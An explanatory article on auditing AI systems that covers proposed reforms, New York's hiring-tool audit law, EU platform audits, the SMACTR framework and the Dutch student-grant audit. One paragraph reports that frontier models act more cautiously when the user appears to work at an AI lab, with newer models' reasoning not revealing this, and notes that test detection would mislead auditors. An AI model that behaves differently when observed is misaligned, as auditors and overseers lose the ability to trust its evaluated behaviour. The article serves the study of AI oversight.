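# Standard frameworks, continuous auditing and central institutions for auditing AI systems

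## What an AI audit is and why three reforms are proposed

An audit is a systematic examination of a system or an organisation against stated criteria. The auditor gathers evidence and reports a conclusion that others can rely on. Finance, health care and education have long used audits. An AI audit applies the same method to a machine-learning model, to a product that contains one, or to the company that builds or runs it.

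Outsiders examine AI systems less rigorously than consumer products, company accounts or food supply chains, according to *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026). Critics of existing AI audits complain that auditors follow no agreed procedure, which makes their reports hard to compare, and that most audits describe a system as it stood on the day of the test. They also object that no established body decides who may work as an AI auditor or checks what auditors do. In response, reformers have proposed standard audit frameworks, continuous auditing, and central institutions that set standards, supervise auditors or conduct audits themselves.

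### The parts of an audit

A Dutch case illustrates these parts. From 2012 to 2023 DUO, the agency that pays student grants, used a simple algorithm to help verify them. The algorithm's inputs were the type of education, the student's age and the distance between the student's home and the parents' home. Outside auditors, working with data and documents from the agency, found that it discriminated indirectly against students with a non-European migration background. A minister apologised in 2024, and the government announced €61 million in compensation for more than 10,000 students. *Can AI be Auditable?* (Verma, Padh and Thelisson, 2025) counts the case among the successes of AI auditing.

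DUO was the auditee, the organisation under examination. The auditors' criterion was, in effect, the rule against indirect discrimination. Without a criterion, they could have reported only a pattern in the numbers. Their evidence was DUO's own material, and their conclusion was that there was bias. DUO and the minister were the readers who had to act on that conclusion.

Setting the criteria is often the hard part of an audit. Ema, Sato and colleagues (2023), in *Advancing AI Audits for Enhanced AI Governance*, list fairness, transparency and safety among the things an auditor may set out to prove, and add that the parties need to agree on a definition of fairness beforehand. Bogen (2025), in *Assessing AI*, a survey for the Center for Democracy and Technology, an American civil-liberties group, similarly says that evaluators should define the acceptable numerical range before they run a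 test. An evaluator who sets the range after seeing the result can choose one that the system passes.

The vocabulary is unsettled too. Brundage and colleagues use "verification" to mean confirming a specific claim, such as how much computing power went into training a model, and "evaluation" to mean measuring some property of a system or a company. An assessment may involve either or both. In their terms, an audit is an assessment that a qualified party carries out systematically to give assurance, which is the justified confidence that readers can place in its conclusion. In *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems*, Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues (2026) instead use "assurance" for an activity, a constructive review of processes and results throughout a system's life. They regard an audit as retrospective and more punitive. Bogen found that people often use these terms interchangeably.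 A buyer who reads that outsiders "assessed" a model therefore learns little without knowing what they examined and which criteria they used.

### Internal or third-party, outputs or processes

Internal auditors work in a unit of the audited company that reports to its board and is separate from the teams they examine. They can see almost everything, but companies rarely publish their findings, and Verma and colleagues note that outsiders do not regard those findings as independent. Brundage and colleagues also worry that managers with a launch date to meet may press safety staff to narrow the scope of a review or sign off early.

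A third-party audit is done by a body independent of both the developer and its customers. This independence makes the audit more credible, but usually means the auditor has less access. *Outsider Oversight* (2022) objected that policy proposals of the time leaned towards internal audits "commissioned, executed, paid for and controlled by the companies being targeted". Internal and third-party audits can still work together. *Facilitate Internal and Independent Evaluations* (2024), from the US telecommunications agency NTIA, notes that a company's own assessment can be one of the main things an outside evaluator verifies, if the company shares it.

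Audits also differ in what they examine. In 2016 journalists at ProPublica studied the outputs of COMPAS, a program that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. Among people who did not reoffend, the program labelled Black defendants high-risk at roughly twice the rate of white defendants. The journalists needed no cooperation from the vendor, which kept its formula secret. *Gender Shades*, a 2018 output audit by Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru, found that IBM's software misidentified the gender of dark-skinned women about 35% of the time, compared with 1% for light-skinned men. IBM then released more diverse training data.

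An output audit can show that something is wrong, but not why, or whether the company would catch the next fault itself. To find that out, an auditor has to examine the company's processes, such as who approves a release, what records staff keep and how the company handles incidents. Brundage and colleagues want audits to cover the whole organisation, partly because a model can do harm inside a company even if it is never released. Process audits can also miss problems, because a company with good paperwork can still produce a bad model. Kim and colleagues, who examine both processes and outputs, say they have not shown that better processes lead to better systems.

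### Who audits AI now

Journalists and academics still do much of the output testing. Commercial firms sell audits, and Desai (2026), who wrote *Schellman CEO*, an opinion piece on who audits the AI auditors, runs one that offers accredited AI assurance. Non-profit organisations such as METR and Transluce, and government institutes in Britain and the United States, test frontier models, the most capable general-purpose ones. In the European Union, member states designate "notified bodies" to check certain high-risk systems. Curi (2026) reported in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* that some of these examiners had been attacked for their ties to effective altruism, a philanthropic movement with a strong interest in AI risk. Demand for audits is still rising. In December 2026 six companies, among them OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, agreed with the White House to hire an external auditor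 by the end of the month. The pledges are voluntary, and Stan (2026) observed in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* that they set no deadline for the auditors to finish.

The most common audit of a frontier model tests what the model can do, and most testers have the same access as an ordinary user. Some evaluators attack the model's safeguards, which is called red-teaming. A few review a developer's own risk report, as METR did for Anthropic. Brundage and colleagues count METR's review among the first to reach the lowest of their four AI Assurance Levels. Auditors can also check the developer's management system, rather than the model, against the international standard ISO 42001, as Tech Policy Press describes. A New York City law created a further market for bias audits of hiring tools.

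### Auditability

Auditability is the degree to which outsiders can independently audit an AI system and the organisation behind it. It depends on records, access and agreed criteria. Verma and colleagues distinguish it from transparency, which is the availability of information about a system's design, data and use, and from explainability, which concerns whether people can understand how the system reaches its results.

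A company might publish a long description of its model but keep no logs of what the model did, leaving an auditor little to check. An auditor can reach firm conclusions about a large neural network, even if nobody can explain it, when the developer has kept a version history, recorded the test results and allowed repeat tests. Transparency and explainability still help. In *Making It Possible for the Auditing of AI*, a systematic review of academic and regulatory work, Li and Goel (2024) list both among six properties that raise auditability, along with traceability, accessibility, reproducibility and understandability.

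*Can AI be Auditable?* concludes that AI can be audited if developers build records and access into their work from the beginning, regulators agree on what they ask for, and auditors have skills, legal protection and a right to see proprietary information. The paper supports this with cases, of which Twitter is one of the more successful. In 2020 users noticed that Twitter's picture-cropping software seemed to favour white faces. The company released the code and offered rewards to outsiders who found biases in it. They and Twitter's own staff confirmed the problem, and Twitter stopped using the software for most image previews.

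These cases illustrate the argument more than they test it. Verma and colleagues concede that good examples are hard to find, because companies tend to correct faults before the public hears of them. COMPAS, their leading example of failure, is a mixed case because journalists did manage to audit its outputs. The vendor denied the bias, and the dispute could not be settled because the vendor kept the formula secret from outsiders.

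### Four obstacles and three reforms

Verma and colleagues use Li and Goel's review to sort the obstacles to AI auditing into four groups. The last column of the table shows which reforms apply to each group.

| Obstacle | What gets in the way | Example | Reform that bears on it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical | Models are complex and opaque | Auditors of a proprietary language model usually cannot see its training data | None directly; continuous auditing can catch changes in behaviour |
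| Organisational | Developers and users keep poor records | Buenos Aires ran face recognition on street cameras without proper logs or accuracy records; a lawsuit revealed that police had searched for nearly 15,000 people who were not fugitives | Standard frameworks, where they specify the records to keep |
| Methodological | Auditors lack shared tools, measures and training | Ojewale and colleagues interviewed 35 auditors in 2024 and found many tools, but not enough to support accountability | Standard frameworks |
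| Regulatory | Rules are abstract, inconsistent or silent about auditors | The EU AI Act demands an external audit only for certain high-risk systems | Central institutions |

Standard frameworks are well matched to the problem they are meant to solve. Brundage and colleagues surveyed third-party assessment at the end of 2025 and found that evaluators worked under confidential contracts, each with its own terms. Developers often left the assessment methods out of their public reports, and sometimes even the evaluator's name. A framework would prescribe common steps, criteria and a report format. Kim and colleagues accept that a one-off audit may well find the same faults as a standardised one, but they argue that with standardised audits, companies know what to expect and readers can compare systems.

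Continuous auditing is meant to address audit conclusions that go out of date. Software constantly collects and checks evidence and sends the results to an auditor, an idea accountants developed in the 1980s. Conclusions go out of date because of drift, a change over time in a system's behaviour or in the data it receives. Microsoft's chatbot Tay, which learned from the people who wrote to it, began to post racist messages within 24 hours of its release in 2016, so an audit on the morning of the launch would have been little guide to its behaviour the next day. Drift is usually slower, but developers update their products often, and Brundage and colleagues warn that a sound conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks.

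Central institutions are proposed to make auditors more independent and competent. Evaluators depend on a developer's goodwill for access and sometimes for money, and qualified people are scarce. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, told Krywko in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that an audit team needs a counterpart for every role on the development team. Partnership on AI suggests that a supervisory body could test auditors' competence regularly, keep a public register and publish disciplinary decisions. Brundage and colleagues want an "auditor of auditors" modelled on the American board that oversees the auditors of listed companies.

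None of this makes a model easier to understand. In August 2026 Transluce reported that frontier models change their behaviour depending on who the user appears to be. The effects were small on average, but the models tended to answer more cautiously when the user appeared to work at an AI laboratory. The written reasoning of older models sometimes showed that they had identified the user, but that of newer models does not. A standard procedure, repeated daily by a licensed auditor, would still give misleading results if the model detected the test.

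### How the reforms depend on one another

Suppose that in January an auditor finds that a hiring tool rejects qualified women two percentage points more often than qualified men, and approves it. In March an automated check measures a gap of five points. A standard framework would set the allowed limit in advance, and without that limit the check can't establish whether five points is a failure.

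Someone must also receive the number. If it goes only to the company's managers, the check is continuous monitoring, a management tool. If it goes to an auditor whom the company can replace at will, the auditor has a reason to interpret it favorably. A supervisory body is meant to counter that incentive. The supervisor needs the framework, because it cannot judge an auditor's work careless without an agreed standard of careful work. Continuous records would also help inspectors reconstruct what the auditor knew at a given time.

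*Audit and Assurance of AI Algorithms* (2021) already combined all three ideas. It held that wider use of AI would make certification and continuous audit mandatory, and that once standards exist, the next step is an administrative body to make sure people follow them. In *The Necessity of AI Audit Standards Boards*, Manheim, Martin and colleagues (2024) dispute putting standards first. They argue that writing audit standards alone is actively harmful because it multiplies inconsistent standards that nobody follows. The journal version (2025) is milder, saying that current approaches "can be" harmful, but it also says that industry-led standards lack credibility and undermine other efforts.

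The disagreement is about how early, imperfect standards affect later ones. Brundage and colleagues expect early norms about access and disclosure to shape what formal oversight can realistically demand. That is a reason to begin before a board exists, but equally a reason for care, because weak norms would shape later rules too. Experience in other industries partly supports each side, and AI's record is too short to settle the question.

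Even with all three reforms in place, flaws in the audit criteria will carry over into the audits. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right*, published in September 2026, warns that a badly built system could miss the harms that most affect people, or protect AI companies more than the public. If a framework leaves out a serious harm, continuous checks will miss it too, and a supervisor will find that the auditors followed the framework.

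## What happened when laws required AI audits

New York City and the European Union require outside audits of some automated systems. New York's Local Law 144, in force since July 2023, covers software that screens candidates for jobs and promotions. The EU's Digital Services Act covers the largest online platforms and search engines. Because the New York audits consist mostly of published numbers, researchers have been able to check them in unusual detail.

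### What New York employers must do

Local Law 144 applies to "automated employment decision tools", programs that use machine learning or similar statistical methods to score, rank or classify candidates. An employer may use such a tool only if an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year. The employer must also post a summary of the results on its website and tell candidates about the tool at least ten business days in advance. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) enforces the law and can impose fines of up to $1,500 per violation per day, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026).

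The required audit is essentially one calculation, which the auditor repeats for sex, for race or ethnicity, and for combinations of the two. DCWP's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023) defines a group's selection rate as the share of its applicants whom the tool advances. The group's impact ratio is its selection rate divided by the highest selection rate of any group. Suppose 200 men and 200 women apply, and the tool advances 60 men and 42 women. The selection rates are 60/200 = 30% and 42/200 = 21%, so the women's impact ratio is 0.21/0.30 = 0.70. If the tool gives scores instead, the auditor compares the share of each group that scores above the median for all applicants.

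Under a rule of thumb called the four-fifths rule, American employment regulators generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination, so they would question a ratio of 0.70. Under Local Law 144, however, the employer could publish that figure and keep using the tool, because the city set no minimum. Groves and colleagues explain in *Auditing Work* (2024) that the law relies on publicity, since applicants could avoid employers with biased tools, and employers would then press vendors for fairer ones.

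### Few employers published an audit

Wright and colleagues (2024), in *Null Compliance*, tested whether a job-seeker could find employers' audit reports and notices to candidates. In October and November 2023, 155 Cornell University students searched the websites and recruitment pages of 391 employers, spending up to 30 minutes on each. They found 18 reports and 13 notices, and only 11 employers had published both. Most of the employers hire Cornell graduates, so the results may not hold for other kinds of work. The students did not apply for any jobs, so they could not see notices that employers emailed to applicants.

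These figures do not show how many employers broke the law, because each employer decides whether its own tool is covered. Under the city's rule, a tool is covered only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule another conclusion. Two companies could use the same software, and only the one that relied on it more would need an audit. An employer without a published report may have no such tool, may consider its tool exempt, or may be withholding an unfavourable result, and outsiders cannot tell which. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance". Of the 26 employers that answered the team's emails, 23 said the law did not apply to them.

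Groves and colleagues analysed 46 public comments on the draft rule and found that vendors had lobbied for narrower definitions, while civil-society groups had warned that employers would use the wording to declare themselves exempt. The team also interviewed 16 auditors and other experts in the second half of 2023, and several called the narrow definition a loophole.

Employers also have a reason to hide a bad result, since a published impact ratio below 0.8 could be used as evidence in a discrimination case. Wright and colleagues put the maximum fine for not complying at $547,500 a year and note that a lawsuit can cost much more. Several auditors said that clients had paid for an audit and then declined to post it. Only nine of the 386 impact ratios in the reports that Wright and colleagues collected were below 0.8, although auditors said in interviews that many tools on the market, perhaps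 most, fall below that level. Selective publication would explain this pattern, but the researchers acknowledge that their data cannot prove it.

### What the published audits left out

For *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) spent more than a year collecting every Local Law 144 audit they could find. By November 2024 they had 44 reports containing 116 audits. In 53% of the audits, at least one impact ratio was below 0.8. That share is much higher than nine in 386, partly because a single audit can contain dozens of ratios and partly because the collection runs a year later.

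Missing data was a bigger problem than the ratios. In 83% of the audits, the tool had assessed some people whose sex or race the auditor did not know, and the rule leaves those people out of the calculation. Gerchick and colleagues worked out how much this could change a group's selection rate. If *s* of a group's *n* known applicants were selected, and *x* other applicants are of unknown sex or race, the group's true selection rate lies between *s*/(*n* + *x*) and (*s* + *x*)/(*n* + *x*). Both bounds assume that all the unknown applicants belonged to the group, but the lower assumes they were all rejected and the upper that they were all selected.

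In the example above, suppose the tool also assessed 40 people of unknown sex. If all 40 were women, the women's selection rate could be as low as 42/240 = 17.5% if none were selected, or as high as 82/240 = 34.2% if all were. With the men's rate held at 30%, the impact ratio could be anywhere from 0.58 to 1.14, so the published 0.70 doesn't show whether women were selected less often than men. Across the real audits, 70% of the ratios could have been below 0.8 under this kind of extreme assumption. When the researchers assumed instead that the unknown applicants resembled the known ones, the share fell to 28%. The true share is probably closer to 28%, but the published reports don't include enough information to confirm this.

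The audit method for tools that score applicants has a different weakness. It measures how often each group scores above the median, but an employer may interview only the top tenth. Men and women could score above the median equally often, giving a perfect ratio of 1.00, even if nearly everyone in the top tenth were a man.

Some audits had little to do with the employer's own hiring. The rule lets auditors pool data from several employers that use the same tool, and readers often could not tell how much of the data came from the employer that posted the report. Auditors may also use artificial test data when real data is too scarce, and they did so in 16% of the reports. In at least one case, the auditor generated applicants' scores with a random-number function.

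The auditors whom Groves and colleagues interviewed said better data was hard to get. The law binds employers, but vendors usually hold the data, and several auditors encountered vendors' secrecy or non-disclosure agreements. One auditor's client had no data on applicants' gender and assumed an even split because the national population is about half female. Another auditor said that, in bad faith, "we could very easily pick rows that would give stellar results". Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, attribute such problems to the city's rules, which leave auditors to decide how to get access to a tool, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it.

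Auditors also disagreed about what independence meant. Some advised clients on fixing problems, while others thought an auditor who gives advice is no longer independent. Interviewees reported that some employers had asked another department in their own company to do the audit, although the final rule excludes anyone employed by the company that uses the tool.

Some employers did not keep up with even a yearly audit. Gerchick and colleagues found 25 reports from 2023 but could match only 13 of them with a report from 2024. Some of the 2024 reports appeared to reuse data from the same period as the year before. Others replaced the earlier report at the same web address, so readers could no longer compare the two.

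Some interviewees reported benefits. One auditor said the law had made clients document their AI systems and talk about responsible use, and several clients bought broader help with managing their data. But these accounts come from people who sell such services, and none shows that applicants were treated more fairly. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, concluded from the interviews that the law had "resoundingly failed" to create an auditing system that made hiring fairer.

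### An enforcement agency that waited for complaints

DCWP relied mainly on complaints to find violations. By September 2024 it had received none, a spokesperson told Columbia News Service (*City’s Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back*, 2024). This is unsurprising because rejected applicants rarely know that a program assessed them, let alone whether the employer should have had it audited. Mayuga (2025), in *Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga*, told the City Council that the agency had no expertise in AI or discrimination and had received no new resources to make up for it.

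In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, published a review of DCWP's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025. The Comptroller's staff interviewed officials, read the agency's procedures and called the city's 311 helpline posing as complainants. DLA Piper reports that 75% of the test calls never reached DCWP. Timko and Schmidt, who work for a firm that sells bias audits, report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that one caller was told to complain to the employer.

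The Comptroller's staff also repeated a DCWP check of 32 companies that had published audits. DCWP had found one problem, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential violations, involving the quality of the audits, the independence of the auditors, the data and the way companies had posted the results. Nobody has established how many of these were real, but both sides checked the same companies, so the difference reflects how carefully they looked. DCWP had barely used its formal procedures or the city technology office that was available to help.

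Wright and colleagues had believed that the law gave DCWP no power to investigate on its own initiative. The Comptroller concluded that DCWP had this power but rarely used it. Cunningham and Witt (2026) point out in *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions* that violations of this law often come to light only through structured reviews. DCWP agreed to adopt ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part, including regular checks that employers renew their audits. It refused to study why it received so few complaints or to set up a process for finding violators without them, saying it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance.

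A new commissioner, Sam Levine, brought the agency a tougher approach from the Federal Trade Commission in 2026, along with more money and staff, according to WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026). That removes part of Mayuga's explanation, but more staff will find few unaudited tools if they still wait for applicants to complain. New York City Council's *A Local Law To conduct a study and publish a report* (2026) now orders research into how such tools affect employees.

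### Yearly audits of large platforms in the EU

*Auditing a Dutch Public Sector Risk Profiling Algorithm* (2025), a study of the DUO case, notes that the Digital Services Act has required yearly independent audits since 2024. Under Article 37 of the Act, platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must pay an outside organisation to check whether they have met their duties. These range from handling users' complaints to assessing the risks that their recommendation algorithms pose to society, so the audits cover far more than New York's.

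In October 2023 the European Commission adopted a delegated regulation that sets detailed rules under the Act for how auditors should work. For each duty, the auditor estimates the risks that the platform breaks the rule, that the platform's own controls miss the breach, and that the auditor misses it too. The auditor uses these estimates to decide how much testing to do, then reaches a "positive", "positive with comments" or "negative" conclusion on each duty. A single negative conclusion makes the overall opinion negative, so a platform that failed one duty gets the same overall grade as a platform that failed ten. Readers have to compare the conclusions on each duty to see how far platforms differ.

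The first platforms published their audit reports in late 2024. Large accounting firms did much of the work, with EY auditing Google and Meta and KPMG auditing TikTok. X hired FTI Consulting, and Wikipedia's operator hired Holistic AI, a specialist firm that had written a fifth of the New York reports in Gerchick and colleagues' collection. The delegated regulation gave auditors common steps and a report template, but few measures of success. For example, it does not specify how far a platform must reduce a risk to children before its precautions count as effective. Auditors draw partly on benchmarks the platform uses, so two positive conclusions may rest on quite different tests.

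Since July 2025, audits have also examined whether platforms that signed a code of conduct on disinformation keep their commitments under it. The delay between the conduct and the published audit has remained. The first audits appeared around November 2024 and looked back to August 2023, when the duties took effect for the first platforms, so some of the conduct they described was 15 months old.

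A platform that receives any audit opinion other than "positive" must explain within a month how it will follow the auditor's recommendations or why it won't. New York's law, by comparison, requires no response. The Commission still decides whether to penalize a platform. Its first fine under the Act, €120 million against X in December 2025, came from an investigation it opened in December 2023, before any platform had to publish an audit.

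### Which audits lead to consequences

*AI auditing: The Broken Bus on the Road to AI Accountability* (Birhane, Steed and colleagues, 2024) surveys what happened after many kinds of audits. The researchers collected 341 academic audit studies from computing conferences between 2018 and 2022. They also examined audits by journalists, campaign groups, governments, law firms and consultancies, and looked for documented effects such as fines, lawsuits or changes to a system.

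Journalists' audits had the clearest effects. Work by ProPublica and The Markup contributed to a settlement in which Facebook stopped using an advertising tool for housing. It also helped end the use of a liver transplant allocation algorithm that favoured rich, urban patients. Campaign groups often got results through the courts. The American Civil Liberties Union won an order that stopped an algorithm from cutting support for people with developmental disabilities in Idaho. Academic audits led to visible change less often, and many did not aim for it. Only 14% of the abstracts of studies of particular products, models or algorithms mentioned accountability.

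The effects of audits that companies commissioned were mostly unclear. The hiring-software company HireVue paid a consultancy called ORCAA to audit its assessments, and HireVue set the scope. It later announced that it would stop analysing candidates' faces, but only after a privacy group had complained to the Federal Trade Commission. Birhane and colleagues class the Digital Services Act's auditors as "internal" because they work under contract to the platforms they audit, although most other writers would call them third parties.

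Birhane and colleagues conclude that an audit's timing and the type of auditor matter less than its goals, its target and how the auditor communicates the results. Audits that named a specific company and made specific demands tended to achieve more. But the researchers chose prominent examples from each field, and journalists publicise their successes, while consultancies usually keep their work confidential. The survey would have missed a private audit that led a company to fix a fault quietly. It is therefore better evidence that publicity and legal pressure can make an audit effective than that commissioned audits achieve little.

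### Which failures the reforms could address

The problems in New York and the EU fall into five groups, and the three reforms would help with some more than others.

| Failure | Evidence | Reform that could help | What would remain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow scope | New York's audits cover sex and race but not age or disability | Standard frameworks, for voluntary audits | Legislators decide what an audit must cover |
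| Auditee discretion | New York employers judge whether their own tools are covered | Central institutions with power to inspect | The legal definition still exempts many tools |
| Missing benchmarks | New York sets no minimum ratio; the EU sets few measures of success | Standard frameworks | A benchmark has no force unless a law or contract gives it some |
| Weak enforcement | DCWP found one problem where the Comptroller found 17 | Central institutions with staff and expertise | Enforcers may still lack money or political support |
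| Stale findings | Only 13 of 25 New York reports had a follow-up that researchers could find | Continuous auditing | Employers can still skip audits that nobody enforces |

Standard frameworks could fix many of the technical faults by requiring auditors to show how missing data might change a result, test the cut-off scores that employers actually use, and reject random numbers as evidence. Some of this work is easy to automate. Galdon Clavell and González Sendino (2025), in *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems*, describe software that their auditing firm built to run the Local Law 144 tests. They still had problems with unreliable data, which faster calculation does not solve.

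The New York record is harder to use as an argument for central institutions, because the city already had an agency in charge. The agency lacked expertise and money, and it did not routinely look for violations. Gerchick and colleagues suggest requiring employers to register an audit with the agency before they use a tool, and having the agency publish all audits in one place. A register would have shown immediately which employers had let their audits lapse, but not which ones wrongly considered themselves exempt. To find those, the agency would need to inspect companies that had registered nothing.

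Continuous auditing would help most where employers already comply and the tool or the applicants change during the year. It would not affect an employer that never commissioned an audit. Unless the law changed, none of the three reforms would require a New York employer to stop using a tool with an impact ratio of 0.70.

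## Standard steps for carrying out an audit

New York's rule set the formula for a bias audit, but auditors still obtained their own data, and employers did not have to act on the result. A procedural framework specifies more before the audit starts: the scope, the criteria, the documents the auditee must hand over, the tests, the thresholds for passing, the form of the report and the follow-up. For a hiring tool, it might treat an impact ratio below 0.8 as a failure and give the employer 30 days to respond.

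A fixed procedure may also make results harder to dismiss. *Closing the AI Accountability Gap* (Raji, Smart et al., 2020) cites international surveys of tax compliance in which a fixed and vetted method was among the most effective ways to get companies to respect an audit and pay in full. However, tax auditors have state powers, so the effect may be weaker for AI auditors who lack them.

### SMACTR, an audit in five stages

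Raji and colleagues, all but one of whom worked at Google, designed an audit that a company's internal auditors carry out before a product launches. They named it SMACTR after its stages: Scoping, Mapping, Artifact Collection, Testing and Reflection. Each stage produces several documents, called artifacts.

| Stage | What goes in | What the auditors do | What comes out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scoping | The product's requirements; the company's AI principles | Decide what the audit is for and whom the product could harm | An ethical review of the intended use; a social impact assessment |
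| Mapping | Existing development records; interviews with staff | Establish who built what, and begin a list of possible failures | A map of the people involved; interview findings |
| Artifact collection | Model cards, which describe a model's performance and intended use; datasheets, which describe its data | Check that the expected documents exist and request missing ones | A completed document checklist |
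| Testing | The system itself; the list of possible failures | Try to provoke those failures | Test results; a chart that ranks risks by likelihood and severity |
| Reflection | Everything above | Compare the results with the company's principles | A final risk analysis; a plan for fixing faults; a summary report |

SMACTR uses a failure modes and effects analysis, a method in which engineers list each way a design could fail and what would follow, then deal with the worst failures first. The auditors start the list during mapping, use it to choose their tests, and update it with the results.

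Raji and colleagues illustrate the procedure with an invented company that wants photo booths to take a picture when the customer smiles. At the scoping stage, the possible harm looks small. During mapping, the auditors realise that the booth could fail people with autism, or people from cultures where smiling is not expected in formal photographs. According to the datasheet, 78% of the faces in the training data belong to people aged 45 or under. Tests confirm that the software works less well for some underrepresented groups, so the auditors and engineers plan to retrain it on more varied faces and let customers choose whether to use it. A second invented project, a program that screens families for child abuse, goes through the same stages. Its errors could leave a child in danger or separate a family without cause, and the company may cancel the project as a result of the audit.

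SMACTR does not supply thresholds. Raji and colleagues ask how close to equal a system's results for different groups must be, but say only that the field could develop tolerable limits, as safety engineers have. They also leave open how a company decides which products to audit and acknowledge that internal auditors share the company's interests. Because both projects are fictional, the paper explains how an audit would run but does not test whether the audit would catch faults that a less formal review would miss.

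### What later frameworks added

*capAI* (Floridi, Holweg and colleagues, 2022) is a 91-page guide for companies that need a conformity assessment under what was then the draft EU AI Act. A conformity assessment is the procedure for showing that a product meets legal requirements. Assessors who follow capAI therefore start from the Act, whereas SMACTR's auditors measure a product against the company's own principles, which the company can word as loosely as it likes. *Complying with future AI regulations in Europe*, by the law firm CMS, describes three outputs of capAI: an internal review covering the key stages of a system's life, a summary datasheet for the EU's public database of high-risk systems, and an optional scorecard for customers.

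Language models created a different problem, because one company trains the model and many others build products on it. Auditors cannot foresee every use by examining only the model, or see how the developer trained it by examining only a product. *Auditing Large Language Models* (Mökander, Schuett and colleagues, 2023) therefore proposes three linked audits. A governance audit covers the company that develops the model, a model audit covers the model after its initial training and before release, and an application audit covers each product built on it. Auditors at each level have to take account of findings from the others. If a model audit found that the model tends to reveal personal data, for instance, the auditor of a medical chatbot built on it would know to test for leaks of patient records. The paper covers what to audit, when and against which criteria, but not who should do the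 work or how to make sure that someone acts on the findings.

These three frameworks are now mainly of historical interest. Floridi and colleagues last revised capAI in July 2022, two years before the EU adopted the final Act. Newer guides follow the final text. They include the Future of Privacy Forum's *EU AI Act Conformity Assessment Guide* (2025), which takes companies through questions such as whether a system is accurate and robust, and a guideline from AESIA, Spain's AI supervisor. ISO and European standards cover some of the same topics. For frontier models, the 2026 proposals of Brundage and colleagues are more detailed about access and evidence. *Conformity assessment procedures under the AI Act* (2026) still lists capAI among the few studies that examine the procedures closely.

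Auditors don't necessarily adopt the frameworks that are published. *Towards AI Accountability Infrastructure* (Ojewale, Steed and colleagues, 2024) cites an earlier survey of 152 audit practitioners, of whom 62% used existing software tools but only 7% used a standardised framework for the whole audit. That survey came before the newer guides, so the share using a framework may have risen since.

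### The Dutch student-grant audit, stage by stage

The audit of DUO, the Dutch student-grant agency, shows what these stages involve for a real system with incomplete records. DUO used a program to look for students who claimed the larger grant for living away from home while still living with their parents. The auditors, from the non-profit foundation Algorithm Audit, did not follow SMACTR, but their work divides into much the same steps.

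The audit's scope came from a 2023 news story, in which journalists reported that of 376 students whom lawyers had defended against DUO's accusations, 367 had a migration background. DUO then asked Algorithm Audit to measure bias in the checking process and to examine how the agency had developed its risk profile. In *Vooringenomenheid voorkomen* (2024), Algorithm Audit declined to judge whether the process was legally discriminatory. It used the Dutch government's 2023 guidelines on algorithms as its criteria. It acknowledged that these would be too strict for assigning blame for decisions made years earlier, but it aimed to help DUO use risk profiles responsibly if the agency ever used them again.

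The auditors mapped the process by reading documents and holding workshops with the agency. The profile scored each student on three factors, with more points for vocational students, younger students and those who lived close to their parents. The total, between 0 and 180, placed the student in one of six risk classes. Officials then worked down each region's list and chose by hand whom to check, following written instructions. Inspectors visited some of those students at home.

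Collecting evidence was harder. The profile was 13 years old, DUO no longer had all the documents, and the auditors could not verify that they had received everything that remained. At first they also lacked the most important data, the students' migration background. Statistics Netherlands supplied this data in May 2024, after the first report was published. To protect privacy, it gave totals for 1,401 groups of students instead of individual records.

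The auditors first tested whether the profile's three factors had any basis. DUO had checked random samples of 387 students in 2014 and 293 in 2017, regardless of their score, and the auditors compared how often different groups had misused the grant. They found no significant differences by age. Type of education mattered in 2014 but not in 2017, and only some distances had a consistent link with misuse. Fewer than 4% of each sample, or roughly a dozen students, had misused the grant, so these tests could easily have missed a real link, and the auditors acknowledged that a larger sample might change the result. They also found that the process as a whole was effective in DUO's sense, because inspectors found misuse in 39% of the cases selected in 2014, about ten times the rate in the random sample.

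The second set of tests measured bias. Algorithm Audit's *Addendum Vooringenomenheid voorkomen* (2024) compared students with a non-European migration background to students of Dutch origin at each step, mainly using data from 2014. The profile rated students with a non-European background high-risk 2.0 times as often. Officials picked them for a home visit 6.2 times as often, and they were 3.0 times as likely to receive a visit that found no misuse. Even among students rated high-risk, officials were 5.5 times as likely to select those with a non-European background.

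Much of the bias therefore entered after the algorithm had run, and an audit limited to the algorithm would have missed it. The auditors found no sign that individual officials were prejudiced. They thought the written instructions, which for example exempted student houses from visits, could be a cause, but explaining the bias was outside the audit's scope. They also could not tell whether either group misused the grant more often, because the random samples were too small.

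Many auditors never obtain data like that from Statistics Netherlands. *Auditing a Dutch Public Sector Risk Profiling Algorithm* (Holstege, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2025) used the DUO case to test whether an audit could be done without it. The researchers' software sorted 214,599 students by the profile's three factors and searched for clusters that the profile rated high-risk unusually often. It found three clusters. The profile had rated 50% of students in one of them high-risk, compared with 19% and 3% in the others. An estimated 41% of students in that cluster had a non-European background, compared with 17% and 10%. A high-risk cluster was to be expected, since the same three factors determined the score. It is more useful to know that the cluster matched a disadvantaged group, but the researchers needed the official statistics to establish this. Without them, an auditor would have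 known only that the cluster was worth investigating.

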